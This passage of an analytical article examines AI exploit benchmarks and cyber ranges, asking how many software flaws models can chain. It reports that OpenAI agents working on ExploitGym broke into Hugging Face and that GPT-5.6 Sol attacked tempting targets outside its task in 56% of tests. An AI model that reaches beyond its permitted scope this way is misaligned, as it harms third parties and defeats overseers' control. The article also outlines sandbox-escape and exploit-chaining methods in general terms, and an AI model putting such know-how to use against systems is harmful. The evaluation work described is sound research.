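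For the top three tiers, the program sets a challenge that the model can't prepare for. To test reading outside the sandbox, for example, it places a random number there and requires the exploit to fetch it. It rearranges the memory between attempts and gives credit only if the exploit works all three times. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed address, and none earned credit under this test.

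V8's sandbox and the engine's other standard defences stay on. But the target is V8 by itself, so even an exploit that reaches Tier 1 never has to get past Chrome's outer sandbox.

### How far the models got

Almost every model could reach the faulty code. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the leading models reached each higher stage. These results are from what Lee and Brumley call the primary arm, where every model uses the same simple harness.

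| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained abilities inside the sandbox | Gained abilities outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Four other public models gained abilities inside the sandbox on three flaws at most, and never got out of it.

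Mythos Preview stood out from the other models in its ability to escape the sandbox. It escaped on 21 of the 35 flaws where it had gained abilities inside, or 60%. Lee and Brumley put its chance of escaping at nearly 100%, but they seem to calculate that only from the 21 flaws where it succeeded. It took 206 turns on average to gain its first ability outside the sandbox, so the 300-turn limit may have prevented some successes.

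In a second arm, the harness also sends the model reminders, such as to keep going if it stops early. Mythos Preview exploited 16 flaws to run its own code in this arm. Cheng and colleagues combine the two arms and count 21 flaws in total. If that total covers the same attempts, the model succeeded on 13 flaws in both arms, five only without reminders and three only with them. The higher total therefore comes from giving the model twice as many attempts.

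The reminders had larger effects on other models. They raised GPT-5.5's count inside the sandbox from 13 flaws to 22, but cut Gemini's from 16 to 8. So part of any model's score reflects the harness.

With Codex, OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one of 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues give two flaws for this combination, as does Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley also works. Both may be using later results. Bugcrowd also says that GPT-5.5 got past the V8 sandbox about half the time, which doesn't match the paper. That claim probably comes from the 20 of the 41 flaws on which the model, using Codex, gained abilities inside the sandbox.

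The two accounts also disagree about who ran the trials. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits for its models but had no part in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report that the company ran all the Claude trials and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. The trials of the best model may not have been independent, though automatic scoring makes this less of a problem.

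### A perfect score, and then newer flaws

By September the original test had become too easy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that the old flaws had been in Astra's training data, so it built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on this test and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on an Italian website.

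The drop from 100% to 39% doesn't prove that Astra had memorised answers, since the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. ExploitBench stops a model from copying an address out of a published exploit, but the model can still remember the general plan. Lee and Brumley saw models draw on known techniques, much as a human researcher would.

### Does ExploitBench contain hidden chains?

Anthropic's Chrome attack and Hacktron's attack on Discord's engine each required a second flaw to escape V8's inner sandbox, so some of Mythos Preview's 18 successes might be two-flaw chains.

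Lee and Brumley state no rule against using a second flaw, and the checks they describe wouldn't detect one. In the lower tiers, the Tier 5 check looks at the lines that Google changed, and most of the Tier 4 checks compare the vulnerable version with the fixed one. The checks in the higher tiers test whether the exploit can do something, not which flaw makes it possible, so a model could even ignore its assigned flaw and use another. Lee and Brumley argue that their design makes a separate check for the intended flaw unnecessary, but that seems right only for the lower tiers.

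While attempting a newer test that OpenAI adapted from ExploitBench, Astra found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain. This suggests that similar chains could have earned credit in ExploitBench itself.

People have also used separate weaknesses to escape this sandbox. Theori's *A Deep Dive into V8 Sandbox Escape Technique Used in In-The-Wild Exploit* describes how one researcher escaped through a weakness in how V8 stored a WebAssembly object. V8's developers patched that weakness separately. It is a second flaw by the definition used here, although exploit writers may treat it as a standard technique because they can reuse it with many V8 flaws.

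ExploitBench probably does contain hidden chains, but the published results don't show how many. Some of the 41 flaws may give access outside the sandbox by themselves. Someone would have to read the transcripts to find out, and Lee and Brumley have published only those of the public models. These don't include Mythos Preview, which produced all 18 successes in the primary arm.

### ExploitGym: 898 flaws and a two-hour limit

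*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, built from 898 flaws. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs and code libraries (such as the video software FFmpeg), 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Some of the team work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but the paper credits the design to the academic members.

The model gets a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it and the program's source code, but by default not the fix. It has one attempt, which lasts two hours in the main test, and has to steal a hidden string, or "flag", that it can read only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. Another AI model then reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. Wang and colleagues count the attempt as a success only if it did.

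The main test ran with standard defences turned off, including V8's sandbox and the random placement of code and data in memory. A follow-up test repeated the successful tasks with those defences on.

| Model | Flags captured by any flaw | Successes with the assigned flaw | Successes when repeated with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
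| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

A model can score low for reasons other than a lack of skill. Opus 4.7 and Gemini often decided that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped early, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks. Some of the flaws may be unexploitable, since Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task. Together, the models exploited 239 of the 898 assigned flaws, including those exploited in some longer runs.

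In the longer, six-hour runs, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 successes. Mythos Preview was still gaining successes well after two hours.

The figure of 157 for Mythos Preview may be slightly too high. For most models, two AI judges assessed each success and people settled the disagreements. For the two Claude models that Anthropic tested, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, Claude Code was the only judge. When Wang and colleagues compared this judge with human reviewers, it wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that had used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, about five of the 157 would also have used an unrelated flaw.

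### When a model uses a different flaw

Mythos Preview captured 69 flags without using the assigned flaw, GPT-5.5 captured 90, and Opus 4.6 captured 21, more than half of its total. A model with a large gap between its two scores can evidently sometimes find another way in.

That ability is useful for building chains, but the gap is a poor measure of it. Wang and colleagues read the attempts and found that models most often came across a stronger flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. More rarely, the model decided that the assigned flaw was useless and searched the program for a new one. A model might also remember other flaws in an old version of the software rather than discover them.

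A stronger model can also have a smaller gap, because a model that exploits the assigned flaw has no need to look for another. GPT-5.5 found more alternative flaws than Mythos Preview, but it also had more tasks where it hadn't exploited the assigned one.

An exploit that uses flaw B instead of the assigned flaw A still has a depth of one, so it isn't a chain. A chain of A and B would probably count as a success with the assigned flaw, because the judge checks whether the exploit used A, not whether A was enough. The 69 extra flags therefore aren't a count of chains, and the 157 may include some chains. With most defences off, though, the models had little reason to build any.

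A model can also attack the test itself. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face in July. The company later built a simulated version from the hardest tasks, with tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Someone who counts only captured flags could mistake such attacks for skill at exploiting the program.

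### Turning the defences back on

When Wang and colleagues switched the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks (29%) and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. These results are more relevant to chains because getting past each defence might require another flaw.

The models usually got past the defences by using known weaknesses in them. To get around random memory placement, they sometimes changed only part of an address or guessed the missing part by trying repeatedly. They escaped V8's sandbox with techniques that other researchers had already described. If those techniques count as flaws, as a sandbox escape did in the Discord chain, many of these exploits have a depth of two. Wang and colleagues don't count them as flaws, and human contestants don't normally list a lucky guess at an address as one either.

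Mythos Preview's results on V8 also show how much a success rate depends on the choice of flaws and the rules. In ExploitBench, it used 18 of 41 V8 flaws (44%) to run its own code. In ExploitGym, it succeeded on 17 of 185 (9%) with the defences on. It had the fix and three attempts in ExploitBench. In ExploitGym, it did not have the fix, and it could not try the sandboxed version of a task it had failed without defences. ExploitGym's V8 flaws also include many found by an automated tool, which tend to be harder to exploit.

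Newer models do better here too. OpenAI reports a success rate on ExploitGym of 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra was tested on all 898 tasks, it succeeded on about 380, more than twice as many as Mythos Preview, although OpenAI may have used different limits. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on both benchmarks.

### One flaw and seven function calls

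Heelan's QuickJS experiment from January 2026 shows how long an exploit can get without using a second flaw. He ran two agents, based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on six versions of the task with different goals and defences. They built more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six, and Opus 4.5 solved four.

In the hardest version, the agent had to write specified text to a file. Heelan had removed the engine's own file functions, and a sandbox stopped the program from starting a command shell. Another defence blocked an ordinary ROP chain. GPT-5.2 instead wrote the file by making the program call seven existing functions in order. The successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the three other agents running at the same time.

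All seven calls depend on one flaw in QuickJS, so the exploit has a depth of one. It also uses known gaps in the defences, but Heelan points out that human exploit writers use the same gaps and don't usually invent a new way round a defence for each exploit. If totals for human exploits leave out these gaps, the model's total should leave them out too for a fair comparison.

QuickJS is also a much easier target than V8, with less than a tenth of the code and complexity of the engines in Chrome and Firefox. Heelan thought models would probably be able to exploit those engines eventually but wouldn't claim it without a test. He urged AI companies to spend large budgets testing models on real, hard targets with zero-days and to publish the number of exploits, even if it was zero. ExploitBench and ExploitGym do only part of this, because they use real software but start from known flaws.

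### Comparisons with people

Neither benchmark has a human baseline, because nobody gave people the same tasks under the same limits. Some of ExploitGym's kernel flaws come from a Google programme in which people had already submitted working exploits. Those exploits show that people can exploit the flaws, but not how long it takes them or how often they fail.

Bugcrowd and Lee, who helped create ExploitBench, informally compare Mythos Preview to human experts. Bugcrowd compares its skills to those of a trained specialist. Lee, who has reported many flaws himself, likens the model to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher, according to The Decoder.

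His best example is CVE-2023-6702, a flaw in V8. *From the Vulnerability to the Victory* (2024) describes an exploit for it that Haein Lee and Yun wrote for v8CTF, a Google programme that pays $10,000 for an exploit that works more than 80% of the time and takes less than five minutes on average. Cheng and colleagues report that the public exploits for this flaw depended partly on chance, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee and the contest exploit's author had once discussed the approach Mythos Preview used, but dismissed it as too complex.

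This is strong evidence that the model can produce expert work, but it is one example, which the researchers picked after seeing the results. The comparison is also about how reliable an exploit for one flaw can be, so it doesn't show that the model can combine more flaws than a person.

### Climbing from one flaw and joining several

Someone who exploits one flaw uses a weak ability, or primitive, to gain a stronger one. In one ExploitGym task, GPT-5.4 started with a five-line input that crashed only a debugging version of V8. It found a way to use the same flaw to read nearby memory in the normal version, and then any memory in the process. It then located a system library and made the program run the code that printed the flag. The exploit used several primitives but only one flaw, and it stopped working when Wang and colleagues switched the defences on.

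Someone who combines flaws has to find another one, usually in another component, that can be used with exactly what the first provides. Gannon's chain against the Galaxy S24 nearly failed because it lacked one such flaw. Neither ExploitBench nor ExploitGym requires a model to search for one.

Exploiting a single flaw and chaining several are overlapping skills. Each memory-corruption flaw in a chain has to be turned into a working exploit, so a model that can't do this for one flaw can't build a chain like Anthropic's against Chrome. ExploitBench also tests whether a model can combine its primitives. A model can earn most of the 16 abilities with separate programs, but to run its own code it needs a single program that works from start to finish. Mythos Preview's 18 successes are therefore good evidence that it can make primitives and combine them. They are weaker evidence that it can build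 long chains of logic flaws, such as MWR Labs' attack on the Samsung phone, where most of the flaws take little work to exploit.

The researchers' wording can hide this distinction. Cheng and colleagues describe combining primitives into complete "attack chains", but such a chain may use only one flaw. Wang and colleagues credit Mythos Preview's later successes partly to chaining vulnerabilities, but their graph shows only how many tasks it had solved by each point. The ExploitBench chart from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, shows the average share of the 16 abilities a model gains, not the number of flaws it uses.

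To measure how success rates vary with the number of flaws, researchers would need groups of tasks that require one flaw, two flaws, three flaws and so on. Every task in these benchmarks has one assigned flaw, so they can't be used for this comparison. Multiplying single-flaw rates is not a reliable substitute, because it assumes that the flaws are equally hard and independent, and that someone has already told the model which ones can be combined. Under those assumptions, Mythos Preview's 44% on ExploitBench would give it about a 19% chance of exploiting two flaws in a row. Some of the 44% may also come from exploits that used two flaws.

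Researchers could learn more from Mythos Preview's 18 successful exploits by running each one against a version of V8 with its assigned flaw fixed, which ExploitBench includes. Any exploit that still worked wouldn't have needed its assigned flaw. For the others, researchers would have to identify any further flaw the exploit used, fix it, and see whether the exploit failed.

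## ChainAgent: counting links between flaws in web applications

ChainAgent, a system for finding exploit chains in web applications, tests chaining more directly than ExploitBench does, because it has to find the flaws itself and work out which of them fit together. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley give a model one known flaw and score what it does with it. *ChainAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system found up to 4.4 times as many correct links on the way to an attacker's goal as a general-purpose coding agent did. (The project is separate from ExploitGym, whose first author is also called Wang.) In a further set of real applications, the deepest chains it found used three flaws.

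### Attack graphs and shortest paths

An attack graph is a diagram of nodes joined by arrows, called edges. In ChainAgent's version, most nodes are flaws, each with a list of what the attacker needs to use it and what it gives them. The attacker's goal is also a node. An edge runs from one flaw to another when the first provides something the second requires. The method is decades old, and according to *Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026), Phillips and Swiler introduced it for computer networks.

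Suppose an invented website has three flaws, and an attacker wants to run code on its server.

| Node | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| A, a database flaw | Nothing | The administrator's password, and the ability to save a file on the server |
| B, an upload flaw | The administrator's password | The ability to save a file on the server |
| C, a file-loading flaw | A file of their own on the server | Code running on the server |
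| Goal | Code running on the server | |

The edges run from A to B, A to C, B to C and C to the goal. The shortest path is easiest to find by working backwards from the goal, which only C leads to. C needs a file on the server, which either A or B can provide. B needs a password, which only A provides, and A needs nothing. The attacker can therefore use A, B and C, or just A and C, so the minimum chain length is two. If the site's owner stopped the database from writing files, the edge from A to C would disappear and the minimum would rise to three, even though the site had no new flaws.

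The shortest path can also leave out flaws that an attack needs. If C needed a secret code as well as a file, and only B revealed the code, the attack would need all three flaws. But A would still have an edge to C, because an edge requires only one match, and the shortest path would still run from A to C to the goal. ChainAgent allows for this when it assembles a chain, by combining several earlier nodes if no single one meets all of a flaw's requirements.

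### What published web chains look like

Before building the system, Wang and colleagues studied 386 web exploit chains from three public collections. They used a language model to break each exploit into steps and checked the results by hand.

Some steps in the chains used ordinary features rather than flaws. In an application called FreePBX, an attacker can use a database flaw to add a command to a list of scheduled tasks, and the scheduler then runs it. Wang and colleagues call a feature used in this way a "functional gadget" and count it as a component of the chain. But the scheduler is working as intended, so the attack uses only one flaw and has a depth of one.

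The 386 chains have 857 components (808 flaws and 49 features), an average of about 2.2 each. Wang and colleagues don't list the length of each chain. If every chain has at least two components, those account for 772 of the 857. The remaining 85 mean that at most 85 chains can have more than two components, so at least 301 have exactly two. In 45% of the links between two flaws, the first flaw gives the attacker a password or other credential needed to exploit the second.

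People presumably wrote most of these exploits, so the average is a reasonable guide to ordinary human work. It is close to the average of two flaws per attempt at Pwn2Own Ireland 2025. But these exploits, like most contest entries, don't show the most flaws people could combine.

### How ChainAgent finds and joins flaws

ChainAgent starts with an application's source code and a goal, such as running code on the server. At first the graph contains only the goal. The system then repeats four steps:

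1. It takes something that a node requires and looks for a flaw or an ordinary feature that would provide it. Notes drawn from the 386 chains suggest where to look. If the attacker needs a login, for example, the notes point to the code that stores and reads passwords.
2. Several agents read the relevant code in parallel. They check whether an attacker's input can reach a dangerous operation despite any checks along the way.
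3. The language model writes down what each new component requires and provides. If the code first checks that the user is an administrator, then administrator rights become a requirement. If it saves files only in one folder, the attacker gains the ability to write only there.
4. The model compares the new component with every node already in the graph, in both directions, and adds an edge wherever they match.

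Each new component has its own requirements, which trigger further searches. ChainAgent also searches forwards for features that could use what a flaw provides, as the scheduler did in FreePBX. It stops when it has nothing left to search for.

Another agent then traces chains back from the goal. If two alternatives do the same job from the same starting point, it chooses the one with fewer components, so ChainAgent isn't designed to build long chains.

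The backward search resembles Gannon's hunt for the missing link in his Galaxy S24 attack.

### The comparison with Codex

Wang and colleagues tested ChainAgent on 15 applications written in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The applications range from 3,900 to about 274,000 lines of code and include WordPress and Joomla. The goal was always to run code on the server. For comparison, the researchers gave OpenAI's Codex the same task. Both systems ran on the same three models, and Codex also ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

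Nobody knows every flaw in these applications, so the researchers built an answer key by pooling the findings from all the runs and adding flaws that were already documented. They had Codex write a test exploit for each candidate. They ran the successful exploits by hand, and two researchers read the source code for the rest. They accepted an edge only after confirming that the first component provided what the second needed. The key contains 307 components that lead to the goal. It might omit flaws that every tool missed, so a tool's score probably overstates how much of the whole problem it solved.

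The table gives what Wang and colleagues call conditional goal-reaching edges, which are edges on a path to the goal where the tool had correctly found the components at both ends. The number of possible edges therefore differs from row to row.

| Tool and model | Real flaws found | Correct edges, out of those possible | Tokens (millions) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainAgent, DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 136 | 185 of 223 | 447 | 7.5 |
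| ChainAgent, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 132 | 107 of 162 | 1,417 | 35.9 |
| ChainAgent, GLM-5.3-Flash | 124 | 90 of 151 | 888 | 28.7 |
| Codex, DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 58 | 42 of 70 | 218 | 3.0 |
| Codex, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 121 | 44 of 109 | 172 | 9.0 |
| Codex, GLM-5.3-Flash | 46 | 23 of 38 | 110 | 8.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 33 | 8 of 18 | 115 | 8.7 |

With DeepSeek, ChainAgent found 2.3 times as many flaws as Codex and 4.4 times as many correct edges. Wang and colleagues describe 2.3 as the largest ratio for flaws, but by their own figures the largest was 2.7, with GLM.

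ChainAgent drew more edges than Codex mostly because it found more components to join. With DeepSeek, ChainAgent had 223 possible edges, about three times as many as Codex, and drew 83% of them, compared with Codex's 60%. With GLM, the two systems drew almost the same share of their possible edges, and ChainAgent's whole lead came from the components it had found.

ChainAgent also used more tokens than Codex, about twice as many with DeepSeek and about eight times as many with the other two models. It found more correct edges per token only with DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues say that Codex stops too early, but they don't report what it would have found if restarted until it had used as many tokens as ChainAgent. They also don't report the monetary cost. The fastest ChainAgent runs averaged about half an hour per application.

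With ChainAgent, each of the three models found between 129 and 137 of the 307 components. Only 52 components were common to all three, and together the models found 234. Someone who wanted more chains could therefore run several models on the same application and merge the graphs. About 6% of the flaws that ChainAgent reported with DeepSeek were false alarms, compared with 27% with GLM.

The comparison included none of the strongest models available in 2026. GPT-5.4 was well behind Claude Mythos Preview in ExploitGym, and here it ran only with Codex. The results show how much a good search procedure can improve a fairly ordinary model, but not how well the best models could do with it.

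### Why 185 edges don't give a chain length

The number of edges in a graph is a poor measure of how long its chains are. Suppose an application has ten flaws that each give administrator access and ten others that each need it. Its graph has 100 edges between flaws, but no chain is longer than two flaws. Another application could have a single chain of five flaws and only four such edges. Wang and colleagues don't give the lengths of the chains in the 15 applications, so the 185 edges could come mostly from short chains.

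The second experiment is more useful. ChainAgent searched the latest versions of 30 popular PHP applications and found 20 flaws, which formed 13 chains in seven of the applications. The paper lists the components of each chain, so the flaws can be counted separately from the features.

| Distinct flaws in the chain | Number of chains |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1, plus an ordinary feature | 4 |

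The last four aren't exploit chains by the definition used here. All 13 average 1.9 flaws, slightly below the 2.1 in the published chains. The three longest chains are in the same application, Paymenter. They start with the same two flaws, which raise the attacker's privileges, and each uses a different third flaw to run code. As with Chrome, the extra flaws gave the attacker alternatives for one link.

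Some of the chains also start with access that an outsider may not have. In the shopping application Ecommerce CodeIgniter Bootstrap, an attacker hides code in an order. When an administrator processes the order, a database flaw causes an error, the application's ordinary error log saves the code in a file, and a second flaw runs that file. The chain has a depth of two, but the attacker needs an administrator's session, which an outsider might need a third flaw to get. ChainAgent reports a requirement like this as an assumption and doesn't count it as a link.

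ChainAgent doesn't run the chains it finds. In an early trial, an agent based on GPT-5.4 took more than an hour on average to set up an application and produce a working exploit, which was too slow to repeat for every candidate. Wang and colleagues tested the 13 chains separately on running applications and report that all of them worked. Nine of the 20 flaws now have CVE identifiers. For the 15 applications in the main comparison, the researchers checked components and edges but don't report running whole chains.

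The ChainAgent paper also has no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether a skilled reviewer with the same source code and a week to work would find fewer links than ChainAgent or deeper chains.

### Do agents fail to chain because they forget?

ChainAgent keeps its findings in a graph outside the model. In *Thinking in Graphs* (October 2026), dos Santos argues that most other agents fail to chain flaws because they lack such a graph, not because their models can't reason far enough. These agents keep everything in a context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, and lose track of earlier findings as it fills up. An agent that stored its findings in a graph database could query the database for the shortest path to the goal.

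The paper's only worked example is an imaginary company network, modelled on a practice network called GOAD. Its graph has 48 nodes and 50 edges. The database returned a path of eight nodes, from a finding that a scanner would rate as medium severity to control of the company's main group of accounts and machines. The abstract calls this an eight-hop path, but a path of eight nodes has seven hops.

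Neither number is the depth of the chain. Five of the nodes are actions, and the other three are things the attacker gains or reaches. The actions depend on perhaps three or four flaws, including a weak password and a badly configured certificate service that lets an ordinary user pose as an administrator.

This case is very weak evidence about agents. The graph's edges were written by hand, so the database found a path that its author had already put there. No agent had to discover the flaws or decide which ones fitted together, and dos Santos acknowledges that doing this reliably is still an open problem. The case also doesn't compare results with those of an agent working without a graph. The whole set of findings was about 3,500 tokens, which a current model can easily hold in its context window. The database's answer was about 54 tokens, so a graph might well let a long attack use fewer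 tokens, but that doesn't show that an agent would have failed without one.

Agents do sometimes fail because they forget earlier findings. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 failed runs by five agents built for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. Forgetting accounted for 18% of the failures, committing too early to one approach for 16%, and failing to join the stages of an attack for 12%. Another 42% came from missing tools or knowledge. Deng and colleagues think the planning failures, including forgetting, all happen because agents can't judge how hard a route will be before they put effort into it.

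An agent can also seem to have forgotten something that it never found. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a task where an agent had to discover a value, complete a series of other actions and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 10 of 15 runs, but in nine of those it had never seen the value. It succeeded in five of the six runs in which it had seen the value, and in a larger study it finished 98% of such runs.

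The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, by contrast, usually found the value but then finished only 36% of the time. Shao and colleagues don't know why, so forgetting remains a possible explanation for that model.

The most direct test of extra memory found no benefit. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, added a store of earlier findings to two versions of the agent PentestGPT. The newer version, using Claude Opus 4.8, broke into all three practice machines with or without the store. It never repeated work, so there was no repetition for the store to prevent, and Lovelace and colleagues concede that the machines were too easy to test forgetting properly. They tried the store with the older version only on the easiest machine, where it nearly tripled the model's thinking time per cycle.

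The failed runs are more informative, though there are only six. In three, Claude Opus 5 attempted a harder machine without the extra store. The agent kept dividing the same two services into smaller and smaller things to test, and in two of the runs it never tried to exploit anything. It didn't repeat any tasks, which suggests that it hadn't lost its earlier findings. The other three runs used the older version with an open model, Kimi K2.5. In each, the agent found what it needed but didn't act on it, although in one it also forgot some earlier results for a while.

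External memory isn't new to these agents either. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists a memory system among the four components that recur across 36 such agents.

ChainAgent, rather than *Thinking in Graphs*, provides the best evidence for the graph idea. When Wang and colleagues removed the explicit record of what each component requires and provides, the number of correct edges fell from 185 to 12. Recording this information in a consistent form helps a model link flaws.

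But another version that kept those records and the graph did almost as badly. It looked for flaws throughout the application first and joined them afterwards, without going back to search for a missing link. It drew only 13 correct edges. The full system had found 108 flaws on a path to the goal, and this version missed 58 of them, although it found 29 others. It was also much worse at joining the flaws it did find, even though it used the same matching step, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why. This version had all the external memory that dos Santos recommends, but it had no way to use a gap in a chain to decide where to look next.

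## Capture-the-flag contests and simulated networks: many steps, few counted flaws

AI models can now complete a 32-step simulated network attack without human help, and they have beaten most of the human teams in several hacking contests. These results are good evidence that models can sustain a long attack, but much weaker evidence of how many flaws they can combine, because the organisers count completed steps or solved tasks rather than distinct flaws.

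The main example is The Last Ones, a cyber range that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to test AI models. A cyber range is a simulated network where a model can try a whole attack.

### What The Last Ones contains

The range has about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections of a network, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The model starts inside the network, as if somebody had already broken in, and has to copy sensitive data out of a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), this requires exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines, working out how unfamiliar programs function and gaining further access.

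AISI's experts built a route through the network and divided it into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. A model's score is the number of steps it completes. During a run, the only feedback the model gets is whether it has finished the whole task. It has a standard set of hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens. When its context window fills, it continues from a summary of its earlier work.

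In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the range is easier than a real network because it has no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours, but doesn't report having timed anyone. There is also no human success rate to compare with the models' results. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI has timed experts on over a third of its shorter, self-contained tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.

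### How far the models got

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. The table shows the main results since then, with ten attempts per model. The last two rows come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with CAISI, its American counterpart.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Attempts finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
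| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July to August | 1 | 17 |
| The leading US models, not named | July to August | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |

An average can misrepresent a typical run. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, but three of its ten attempts reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, averaged only one more step than Opus 4.6, but it finished once and Opus 4.6 never did.

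A model must also be very reliable to finish a long exercise. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, it would need to succeed at each about 96% of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98% of the time to finish six. In practice, failures are less evenly spread. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, did about as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

AISI points out that the scores alone can't show why a model stalls like this. The model may not know how to get past that particular step, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going. The security company Irregular describes the second problem in *CyScenarioBench*, its account of a test made of long attack scenarios. It says models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, choose between branches or recover from their own mistakes.

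The budget also affects how many steps a model completes. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they studied on The Last Ones, including Opus 4.6, were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A run of that length with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so the model's 16 steps partly reflect how much AISI was willing to spend. The newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off before the limit, at a high average that was still below 32 steps.

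That version also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's range based on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial part.

### Why 32 steps are not 32 flaws

Most steps in an intrusion don't need a new flaw. Consider an invented attack by someone who already controls one office computer.

| Step | Does it need a new flaw? |
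|---|---|
| Search the network for other machines | No |
| Break into an outdated file server | Yes |
| Find a database password in a saved script | No |
| Log in to the database with that password | No |
| Discover that an administrator uses the same password | No |
| Log in to the backup server as the administrator | No |
| Copy the backups | No |

The attack has seven steps and one software flaw. A stricter auditor might also count the saved password and its reuse as configuration mistakes, which would make three flaws. By either count, most of the steps are looking around or logging in with valid credentials.

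In The Last Ones, too, only some kinds of work need a flaw. Exploitation needs one by definition, and stealing credentials sometimes does. Exploring the network, moving between machines with a stolen password and studying a program don't need one, although studying a program may reveal a flaw that the attacker uses later.

AISI's posts about the range, the joint assessment with CAISI, and the description by McFadyen and colleagues do not include a count of its distinct flaws. If AISI has published one, it is probably in the technical paper that introduced the range. The range must have more than one flaw, because AISI says its ranges contain vulnerabilities arranged in sequence, but it almost certainly has far fewer than 32. AISI's own experts put the flaws there, so AISI could easily supply the number.

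Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) presents the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face as a complete autonomous attack on a real company's network. Thousands of actions were logged in the intrusion, but that count does not measure chain depth either.

Even if AISI published the number of flaws, six in a network intrusion wouldn't be equivalent to six in a browser exploit. A browser exploit usually has to use every flaw during one visit to a page, and a single crash can end it. An intruder who has taken over a file server can normally stay there and spend hours trying to reach the next machine. Another flaw therefore adds less risk of failure to an intrusion than to a browser exploit, particularly on a network that nobody is monitoring.

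The starting point also affects the count. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model used progress that a different model had already made against the same system. The second model could therefore get further with fewer flaws. The Last Ones gives every model a similar advantage by starting it inside the network. The 32 steps therefore leave out whatever flaw or stolen password a real attacker would have used to get in.

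### A harder network with no planted route

A planted route makes chaining easier because the range's designers have already made sure that the flaws fit together, so a flaw that a model finds is likely to help it get further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a range that AISI built with stronger security and without deliberately including any way to break in.

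Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it has three separately managed Windows networks for offices, administrators and researchers. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators' most sensitive work and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The model starts without a login and must recover the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research network.

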